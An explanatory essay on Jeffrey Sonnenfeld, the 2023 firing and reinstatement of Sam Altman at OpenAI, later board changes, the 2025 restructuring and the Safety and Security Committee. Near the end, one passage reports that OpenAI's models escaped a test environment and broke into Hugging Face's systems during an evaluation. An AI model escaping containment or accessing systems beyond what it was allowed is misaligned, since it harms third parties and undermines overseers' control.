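# Jeffrey Sonnenfeld on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI and its new board

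## Altman's firing, his return and the new board

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Lester Crown Professor in Management Practice and a senior associate dean at the Yale School of Management, studies chief executives and the boards that hire and fire them. He previously taught at Harvard and Emory for a decade each. He also founded and leads the Chief Executive Leadership Institute, a nonprofit for research and teaching on corporate leadership. *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld*, a biographical page from the business research group The Conference Board, describes the institute as the world's first school for incumbent chief executives. Its guests have included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who had a large part in the events below. Sonnenfeld is a useful source for reporters covering boardroom disputes because he knows many of the people involved and is used to the press. He contributes to CNBC and writes columns for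 Fortune, Time, Chief Executive and Corporate Board Member, according to *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld*, a profile from the National Association of Corporate Directors. One of his books, *Firing Back* (2007, with Andrew Ward), is about how chief executives recover after losing their jobs.

Fortune's *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld* page lists several of his 2026 columns on the governance of AI. He has also written about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whom the company's directors fired on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take back within five days. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) summarise the episode in one sentence of *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, a column on a similar reversal at the chipmaker. They write that the directors dismissed Altman over candour, an employee uprising restored him, and most of the board that had dismissed him had to leave.

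### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms humans) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. In its announcement that year, OpenAI said it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise so much money and still serve the mission, so it set up a hybrid that it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return on their stakes up to a limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

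OpenAI's nonprofit board kept control of the capped-profit subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive of the whole organisation. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion, held a minority stake in the subsidiary but had no seat on the board, and neither did venture capital investors such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, traced the directors' freedom to the duty they owed. Directors of an ordinary company have a fiduciary duty, or legal obligation, to look after shareholders' interests, and shareholders who dislike a decision can vote them out. OpenAI wrote in its charter that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and its investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino that the board could "essentially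 take decisions unilaterally", though she added that investors still had a good deal of influence because they provided the capital. Microsoft also supplied the computing power on which OpenAI's models ran.

In the months before the firing, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the investor Shivon Zilis and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd all left the board, and by late 2023 six directors remained. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under bylaws dating from 2016, a majority of directors, which was now four of the six, could remove any colleague by written consent,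 without warning or a formal meeting.

### From the firing to the agreement

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner cast those four votes. On Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco, Altman learned on a video call that he had lost his job and his seat on the board. In a statement that day, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), the directors wrote that they had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered them in their responsibilities. They gave no example. In an internal memo that Axios obtained, management told staff that malfeasance was not the reason. The directors also wrote in their statement that a majority of the board was independent (free of ties to management or investors that could sway their judgement) and that the independent directors held no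 equity in OpenAI. With Altman and Brockman gone, three of the four remaining directors were independent.

Almost nobody outside the group of four knew in advance. Nadella learned of the firing about a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cites. The following Monday, he told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that he would press for changes to OpenAI's governance. Brockman wrote on X that he had not known of the meeting, even though he chaired the board. The directors removed him as chair and as a director, and announced that he would stay on as an employee under the new chief executive. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, then resigned too.

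The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive while they looked for a permanent successor. Murati had joined OpenAI in 2018 and led the development of ChatGPT. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounted that she held the post for two days and spent them trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. The Verge reported that on Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but then missed the deadline for doing so. Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate in person. That night the directors rejected his return and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

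Shear's appointment did not end the dispute. He had left Twitch early in 2023, nine years after Amazon bought it for nearly $1 billion, and had not worked at OpenAI before. During his two days in charge, he threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. By Monday afternoon, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, was publicly calling on him to quit.

Within hours of Shear's appointment, Nadella (2023) wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, dated 19 November, that he looked forward to working with Shear and OpenAI's new leadership. He also announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and promised them resources. Microsoft soon extended the offer to everyone at OpenAI who wanted to come. In interviews on Monday, Nadella said he would back Altman at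 either company and was open to Altman's return to OpenAI if its governance problems were solved.

The staff letter, which mentioned the Microsoft offer, appeared on Monday 20 November. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces it in full. The signatories wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had "undermined our mission and company". They complained that the directors had never backed their allegations with written evidence, despite many requests, and that OpenAI's managers believed the board was negotiating in bad faith. They objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days. They also alleged that, in a conversation with senior managers, the directors had called letting OpenAI be destroyed "consistent with the mission".

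The signatories hedged their threat somewhat, writing that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were positions for all OpenAI employees. They then wrote that they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their conditions. All current directors had to resign, but first the board had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate both Altman and Brockman.

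Published counts differ because employees kept signing through the day. Neowin reported nearly 500 signatures out of more than 700 employees. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500, as did InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, which named Murati among the signatories. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, about 97 per cent, had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Some reasons for signing had little to do with the quality of the board, which affects how far the total reflects employees' judgement of the directors.

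Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman on Friday, signed the letter on Monday even though it demanded his own resignation. He wrote on X that day, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," but did not say that he would leave the board. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff had pressed him all weekend to change his position.

That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, were working for Altman's return, and some were looking into legal action to force the board to act. Competitors were recruiting OpenAI's staff, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of researchers who sent him their CVs. Some of OpenAI's customers were making enquiries at rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere. The three directors were still holding out on Monday night, and a person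 with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that they were prepared to test whether employees would leave. Late that evening Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

The two sides reached terms on Tuesday 21 November. Late that night in San Francisco, OpenAI announced on X "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with what it called a new initial board (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Shear stepped aside and wrote that he was "deeply pleased". Nadella called the board changes "a first essential step" towards more stable governance.

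### The terms and the three directors

The formal handover took another eight days. On Wednesday 29 November OpenAI published messages to staff from Altman and Taylor, who was by then chair of the board. These messages contain most of what the public learned about the settlement at the time. Altman became chief executive again, and Murati became chief technology officer again. Brockman also returned, and Altman described himself and Brockman as partners in running the company, but neither regained his board seat.

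Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at OpenAI. Of the four directors who had voted for the firing, only D'Angelo stayed. Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman returned to the company, as the staff letter had demanded, and Taylor was one of the two board candidates the employees had suggested. The other, Hurd, did not join the board, although Altman thanked him for his help during the crisis. The letter's demand that every director resign was not met.

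Bret Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board until Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, as O'Brien (2023) noted for the Associated Press in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*. Earlier, he had co-created Google Maps and served as Facebook's chief technology officer, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*.

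Larry Summers is an economist and former US Treasury secretary. Altman named him, along with Taylor, Hurd and Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky, among the people who had "put their lives on hold" to help during the crisis.

Adam D'Angelo, who was still running Quora, was the only member of the new board who had been a director during the events that led to the firing. He had also been one of the three directors who held out after Sutskever changed sides.

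Microsoft received a non-voting observer, who may attend board meetings. Twelve days earlier, the company had no representative in the boardroom. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported the arrangement alongside the criticism that OpenAI's structure had let a nonprofit board remove the chief executive without consulting its largest investors.

The new directors also promised a review of what had happened. Taylor announced on 29 November that an independent committee of the board would oversee it. On 8 December he said that he and Summers made up the committee, and that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin. D'Angelo, who had taken part in the events, was not a member. The lawyers finished the review in March 2024.

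The board of three was meant to be temporary. Taylor promised to recruit a larger board, with experience "from technology to safety to policy", and to strengthen OpenAI's governance so that users, customers, employees, partners and the wider community could trust it. He did not say how many directors it would have.

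## Sonnenfeld's account of good boards and the dispute over Altman's return

While the revolt at OpenAI was still going on, Sonnenfeld spoke about it to a reporter for Business Insider's *Sam Altman inspired a mass defection at OpenAI* (2023). The article appeared on the morning of Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, and OpenAI announced Altman's return late that night.

### His statements on OpenAI

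Sonnenfeld said of Altman, "I don't know anybody who has this degree of loyalty, affection, and respect." The staff letter surprised him because people in technology are usually more attached to their work than to the person in charge. He compared Altman with Steve Jobs, whom Apple pushed aside in the mid-1980s. Jobs had many loyal followers, Sonnenfeld said, but "there was no mass defection when he was replaced".

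These remarks are about how employees felt towards Altman. In the article, Sonnenfeld takes no position on whether the directors were right to fire him or whether he should return. A chief executive can be popular with staff and still mislead the board. The directors complained about Altman's candour with them, which most of OpenAI's 770 employees could not observe.

Sonnenfeld also pointed out that OpenAI's employees could easily find other jobs because so many organisations wanted people with AI expertise. That weakens his comparison with Apple, since employees with other options risk little by threatening to quit. The South African outlet Daily Maverick (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had promised everyone at OpenAI a position that "matches your compensation". Apple's staff had no such offer when Jobs lost his post.

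His praise for chief executives also deserves some skepticism. He named three besides Altman as exceptionally popular: Ken Frazier, formerly of the drugmaker Merck, Indra Nooyi, formerly of PepsiCo, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Frazier and Nooyi have both received leadership awards that Sonnenfeld presents at Yale, and Benioff was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers that week. Sonnenfeld said that nobody in technology was more respected than Altman, and then that "most of us had never heard of him a year ago".

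There is no known statement by Sonnenfeld assessing Altman's reinstatement or the new directors. He mentions the episode in one sentence of the 2026 column about Nvidia but gives no opinion on either.

He has also written about OpenAI's investors in a different context. In *Dizzying deal delirium*, an October 2025 Fortune column, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) described how a few technology companies had become one another's shareholders, suppliers and customers. Nvidia was investing $100 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI was taking a 10 per cent stake in Nvidia's rival AMD, and Microsoft was a major shareholder in OpenAI and a big customer of CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia partly owned. OpenAI had also committed to buying $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, while its expected revenue for 2025 was $13 billion. They feared that one company's failure could bring down the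 others.

They said poor governance might also end the boom. They argued that AI companies resembled the cryptocurrency exchanges of the early 2020s, with uneven governance and little regulatory oversight, but that much more money was now at stake. The column criticizes the whole industry and does not discuss Microsoft's part in the events of 2023 or the board that came out of them.

*Anthropic's most powerful AI model just exposed a crisis in corporate governance* (2026), a later column by Sonnenfeld, Henriques and two co-authors, sets out how banks, hospitals, retailers and logistics firms should control AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It expressly leaves out the oversight of "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI.

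### What he thinks makes a board fail

Sonnenfeld's views on board independence have to come from his writing about other institutions. The closest in time is a Fortune column he published seven weeks after Altman's return, *Yale management professor: 'Harvard's board is guilty of 5 key failures'* (2024). Claudine Gay had just resigned as Harvard's president after six months in office, following criticism of her response to antisemitism on campus and allegations of plagiarism in her research. The column is about the Harvard Corporation, the university's main governing body, which had declared its confidence in Gay only weeks before.

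Sonnenfeld knew about half of the Corporation's members and admired their expertise and character, but he noted that he had said the same about the board of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He said able people can make bad decisions together through what the psychologist Irving Janis called "groupthink", in which members of a close group go along with one another when they ought to object. On this view, an outsider can learn rather little about how a board will behave from its directors' qualifications.

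He has been similarly doubtful about formal safeguards. In a 2013 New York Times opinion article, he defended Jamie Dimon, who was both chairman and chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, against shareholders who wanted to split the two jobs. He wrote that separating them was "no panacea". Sonnenfeld knew Dimon, who had taken part in his institute, but the general point fits what he later wrote about Harvard.

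The five failures he found at Harvard were mostly failures of conduct:

- The Corporation chose Gay after a hasty search.
- It was slow to respond to worried students, alumni and donors.
- It rejected the plagiarism allegations before anyone had examined them properly, and threatened the press with litigation.
- It protected the president at the expense of the university's reputation. Sonnenfeld treated this as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which directors owe to the institution and its stakeholders and not to an executive.
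- It reversed its support for Gay without explaining why, which left the faculty in the dark and let outsiders supply their own explanations.

As remedies he wanted a faculty panel from several disciplines, separate outside lawyers and a public account of the reasons.

Sonnenfeld did not mention OpenAI in that column, and he may not accept a comparison. Still, the directors who fired Altman do badly on several of his standards. They gave no example of the conduct they complained of. They did not prepare employees or Microsoft for the decision, and outside lawyers came in only after Altman had returned. People were left to speculate about the directors' motives, much as they were at Harvard. Formal safeguards were of little help either, since OpenAI in 2023 already had a chair who was not the chief executive, and three of its six directors were independent.

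The duty of loyalty, though, supports the directors' case. If they believed that Altman was misleading them, then by Sonnenfeld's reasoning about Harvard, they should have put the institution ahead of the executive. It is harder to say whose interests the institution served. At Harvard, he could point to students, faculty, staff and alumni. OpenAI's directors owed their main duty to humanity, which could not express a collective view, and the employees who signed a letter had their own interests in the outcome.

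### What the staff letter is evidence of

One reading of the letter is that well-informed employees judged their board to be incompetent. Even without knowing whether Altman had misled the directors, they could see how the directors were running the company. The board had appointed two interim chief executives within three days and had shown staff no written evidence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, similarly says that the directors had come to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go.

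The best evidence for this reading is that people who doubted Altman also signed the letter, which admiration for him does not explain well. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* draws on more than 300 interviews, including interviews with over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees. According to an article on the book in the Chinese magazine China Entrepreneur, *How did a CEO dismissed over a "lack of trust" return to the boardroom?* (2026), Murati had taken problems with Altman's management to the board before the firing and was then the first to sign. Sutskever, who had told Altman on the video call that he was fired, also signed.

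At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. The Chinese site ifeng Tech reported her remarks in *Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's dismissal* (2026) and noted that they matched her testimony that April in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In that testimony she also acknowledged concerns about the way Altman led.

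Murati's prediction may well be right, but it does not show that the board was incompetent. If more than 700 of 770 employees were ready to leave, OpenAI was in danger whatever their reasons. Murati had also helped create the situation she described. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was deciding it. If Murati, as interim chief executive, had supported the directors and explained their reasons to staff, fewer people might have signed. Toner has an interest in this account, since it moves some of the blame from the board to Murati.

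The competing explanation for the letter is money and fear. Fox Business's *OpenAI board scrubbed stabilizing the $90B company after chaos* put OpenAI's value at $90 billion and warned that it would plummet if hundreds of employees left. Many employees held stakes in the company, and a pending tender offer would let outside investors buy some of those stakes. Stephen B. Young, a leadership expert whom Business Insider interviewed alongside Sonnenfeld, thought that people who believed they had joined the next Facebook or Google would naturally be upset to lose the person responsible for getting them there. He added that emotions and personalities matter more in a company of fewer than 800 people.

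Microsoft's promise to match pay protected employees' salaries, but not the value of their stakes in OpenAI if the staff left. An employee who cared mainly about money therefore still had good reason to sign the letter, and as much reason to hope that nobody would have to carry out its threat. Signing helped to bring Altman back, and his return kept the stakes valuable. The letter's hedged threat fits this motive, though it also fits people who had not made up their minds.

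Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that money had influenced some of the signatories, who were about to profit from the tender offer, and that others were afraid to go against Altman. She also said that many people cared about their colleagues and did not want the company to collapse. Fear is hard to measure from outside, but Sutskever's case shows that there was pressure from colleagues that weekend.

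In *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, a column for Chief Executive, the management adviser Ram Charan was less interested in the motives. He thought outsiders would probably never learn the whole truth, and that the important thing was a change in the relationship between labour and capital. The letter gave OpenAI's employees a power over the board that its bylaws did not, whether or not they were right about the directors.

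### Whether the directors had cause

The letter also leaves open whether Altman deserved to lose his job. Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University, defended the directors in Fortune (2023) six days after the agreement. She argued that a nonprofit's directors are responsible for its mission and have cause to act if they feel the chief executive is not fulfilling it. She suggested that OpenAI's directors might have disagreed with Altman over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is named in OpenAI's mission. Days before the firing, Altman had called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless term" on the podcast Hard Fork.

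That suggestion has not held up well. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that WilmerHale attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" in its review. Skeet's general argument still holds, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot check whether the company is keeping to its mission.

Toner's account of the firing is mostly about such failures to inform the board. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors and misrepresented what was happening at the company. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, used one of her examples in his headline, that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, replied that he was disappointed to see her "revisit these issues". In his statement, included in Kelly's *Former OpenAI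 exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*, he said the review had found that the decision did not rest on concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. This finding rules out several possible reasons for the firing, but it does not answer Toner's complaint about what Altman had told the directors.

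Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that they "stand by the board's action to dismiss Mr. Altman", as BGR reported. One can agree with them and still think the four directors handled the dismissal badly. An article from the Swiss business school IMD came close to this position at the time. It assumed that the directors wanted to slow AI development for safety, and argued that their poor governance had achieved the opposite, because people who worried about safety would now struggle to be taken seriously. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an investor in OpenAI, called concern about existential risk misplaced. If the review is right about the reasons for the firing, he was criticizing a motive the directors did not have.

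Altman said in 2025 that the episode had been a failure of governance. Almost everyone in the dispute could agree, whether they think the failure was firing him or bringing him back.

### Microsoft and the control of OpenAI

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, warned on 19 November, when it looked likely that Altman would return and the directors would have to leave, that it was not a good sign if investors could overpower the board so easily, whatever its reasons for firing him. The Fortune (2023) article about his warning recalled that Altman had often mentioned the board's power to fire him and had said, "No one person should be trusted here." The directors used that power, but Altman was reinstated less than five days later.

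In MacLellan's *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (2023), Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, also asked who had control under OpenAI's nonprofit structure. The directors had the legal authority to choose a chief executive, but this gave them little control because they lacked the money, the computing power and the loyalty of the staff.

The case for Microsoft is that it kept a working company together when the directors had put it at risk. An opinion column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard argued that a principal investor belongs on the board because it has money at stake, which makes it accountable for results in a way that directors without a stake are not. The columnist credited the four directors with "courage uncommon in the boardroom" but thought they should have consulted Microsoft, since their decision could have shut OpenAI down.

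The advice to consult Microsoft is sound, and the directors could have followed it without giving up any control. Giving Microsoft a board seat is harder to defend, because its director would have brought in the interest that OpenAI's structure was meant to keep out.

Microsoft's job offer that weekend reassured OpenAI's employees, but it also made their threat to leave believable, because hundreds could go together without looking for work. Daily Maverick pointed out that Microsoft would in effect have acquired OpenAI's talent without buying the company. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position whether or not Altman went back, and the directors had nothing comparable to offer the staff.

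### What would settle the dispute

Only 23 employees did not sign the letter, so comparing signing rates between employees with and without valuable stakes would do little to show which of the two readings is right. The timing of the signatures would be more useful. If most people signed before they knew that Microsoft would match their pay, Microsoft's offer explains less of the result. If recent hires with little or no equity signed as quickly as employees who were about to sell, the tender offer also explains less.

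Private messages from that weekend and testimony from ordinary employees would help with the question of fear. Murati and Toner have both given evidence in Musk's lawsuit, but each has a decision of her own to defend. The most valuable evidence about the board's competence would be a record of what the directors told senior managers between Friday and Monday. Executives who still wanted Altman back after seeing detailed evidence against him were making a judgement about the company's interests. But if the directors showed them nothing, as the staff letter alleged, the executives had little reason to side with the board.

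## Whether the new board repaired OpenAI's oversight

The four directors who fired Altman had the legal power to do so. By Toner's account, though, they could not rely on what he told them, and they could not uphold the dismissal once employees and investors threatened to leave. To do better, their successors would need legal power over the chief executive, reliable information about the company, and the ability to carry out a decision that staff and investors dislike. OpenAI has changed its board and legal structure several times since November 2023. These changes have done the most to improve the directors' information and the least to help them carry out such a decision.

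### The board of three

On 29 November 2023, Taylor (2023) wrote on X that the board would focus on stabilising the company, recruiting a "qualified and diverse board" and improving its governance procedures. He said he already had a full set of commitments before becoming chair, and that he intended to step away once "these transitional tasks" were complete and leave OpenAI's oversight to his colleagues.

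Governance advisers were already criticizing the board. MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, noted that all three directors were white men, now that Toner and McCauley had left. Greg Lau, who leads the board advisory practice at RSR Partners, told her that Summers and Taylor would "bring a sense of order" but that OpenAI needed directors who understood AI and the arguments about its future. Patricia Lenkov, founder of Agility Executive Search, wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more governance experience and people from other parts of the world. She also thought three directors were too few to challenge one another and avoid groupthink, the danger Sonnenfeld later described at Harvard.

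The reply to these objections was that the board was transitional. OpenAI had called it an "initial" board, and MacLellan accepted that it would probably grow. That is a fair answer to the objection about size but a weaker one about expertise, because the three men were about to choose their own colleagues and oversee the inquiry into Altman's firing.

The nonprofit board kept its legal power over the chief executive. None of its three members worked at OpenAI, while three of the six members before the firing did. The new board was probably less well informed, because Toner, McCauley and Sutskever took with them much of what the old board knew about Altman, and Sutskever had been its leading scientist. Taylor and Summers were better placed to defend an unpopular decision, since both were well known and the staff letter had suggested Taylor by name.

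The new directors' first job was to calm the company, and Lenkov advised them to declare their "unequivocal support for Sam Altman". Such a declaration may reassure employees, but it will make it harder for the directors to act against him soon afterwards.

### The enlarged board and the WilmerHale review

In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven members, six of them from outside the company. Chief executives often sit on their own boards. Altman's seat gave him a say in choosing future directors and a place in most of the board's discussions, though his one vote in seven would not be enough to prevent his dismissal.

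Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought the new directors had the gravitas the old board had lacked. He noted that they had no known strong ties to Altman, so Altman could not count on them in another crisis. His main complaint was that, as far as he could tell, none of the three understood AI technically or had spoken publicly about its risks. With Sutskever, Toner and Brockman gone from the board, nobody was well equipped to check Altman's technical claims. Enlarging the board therefore made it more independent and more credible but did not add the knowledge Lau had asked for.

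OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and more board committees. The most useful measure for keeping the directors informed was an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The old board had relied on a few senior executives who were willing to complain about their own chief executive. A hotline lets more people reach the directors, provided they trust it.

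The findings of the WilmerHale review, which Taylor and Summers had commissioned as a special committee of the board, came out the same day. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. They found that the directors had expected his dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. They also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

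WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings leave open whether he deserved to lose his job, because conduct can be serious enough to justify a dismissal without requiring one. The firm also found that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons, which supports the view that they sincerely believed Altman had not been candid, whether or not he had misled them.

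OpenAI published only a few paragraphs summarising WilmerHale's review, and as Gerut noted, they did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Mowshowitz quoted a Washington Post report in which someone WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no confidential way to share relevant information. Employees may well have been cautious about criticising a chief executive who was back in charge. Taylor and Summers were also in an awkward position because they owed their seats to the agreement that had brought Altman back. None of this shows that the lawyers reached the wrong conclusion, and they had documents and witnesses that others lacked, but outsiders cannot check their work.

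The review confirmed that the board could dismiss a chief executive at its discretion. It may also have taught the new directors a lot about Altman, but the special committee used the review's findings to recommend that the full board endorse his return.

More evidence has since come from the press and the courts. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for The New Yorker, reviewing previously undisclosed internal memos and interviewing more than 100 people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. In May 2026, Murati testified by video deposition in Musk's lawsuit. She said that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

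A jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati was right about Altman. If she was, the directors need sources of information that do not pass through the chief executive.

### Legal control after the 2025 restructuring

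In October 2025, OpenAI's capped-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' returns, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The company's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

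The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms of the Foundation's control. As long as the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares in the company, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call this power "sole", so it does not rule out someone else having it too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

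These powers do not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) explained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 per cent stake and still control the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups critical of the restructuring.

The Foundation still has legal power over the chief executive, but that power is less direct. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman themselves. He now runs a company with its own board, and the Foundation could replace that board's members if they refused to act against him.

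Before the restructuring, OpenAI's directors owed their main duty to humanity in everything they did. Now the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but on other matters they may also weigh shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, regards the safety duty as the most important concession the attorneys general won. It also points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". It is unclear, for example, whether dismissing a chief executive for misleading the board would qualify.

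The restructuring also brought the directors into closer contact with possible allies, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under existing state law, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held in the state. OpenAI has now agreed to meet the California attorney general's office regularly and to give it 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a material reduction in the rights of its special shares. An attorney general can enforce OpenAI's promises, but this would do little to keep its researchers from leaving.

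### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led it, so Altman was helping to oversee decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of the company's leading safety researchers, had just left. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" and noted that Altman's place on the committee might draw scrutiny.

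The committee became stronger over the following months. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with experience in cybersecurity, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety, followed in August. In September the board widened the committee's authority, Kolter became chair, and Altman left the committee.

Under the 2025 agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can observe all meetings of its board and receives the information its directors regularly receive. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told KPBS (2025) that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role."

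Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and that other releases had slipped because it asked for more information before its final review. He said the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reported his testimony, found it encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The committee is still the clearest improvement since 2023, because its members can demand technical information and stop a release if the answers do not satisfy them.

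An incident in the summer of 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The committee's veto over releases could not have prevented this, because the models did the damage during testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and there had been earlier warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Even directors with full rights to information cannot learn from management about problems that management has missed or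 judged unimportant.

More staff would help the committee gather its own information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. When lawyers asked Taylor at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Safety research belongs in the company, but the Foundation has to judge whether the company is doing it properly and needs staff to do so.

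### Two boards with nearly the same members

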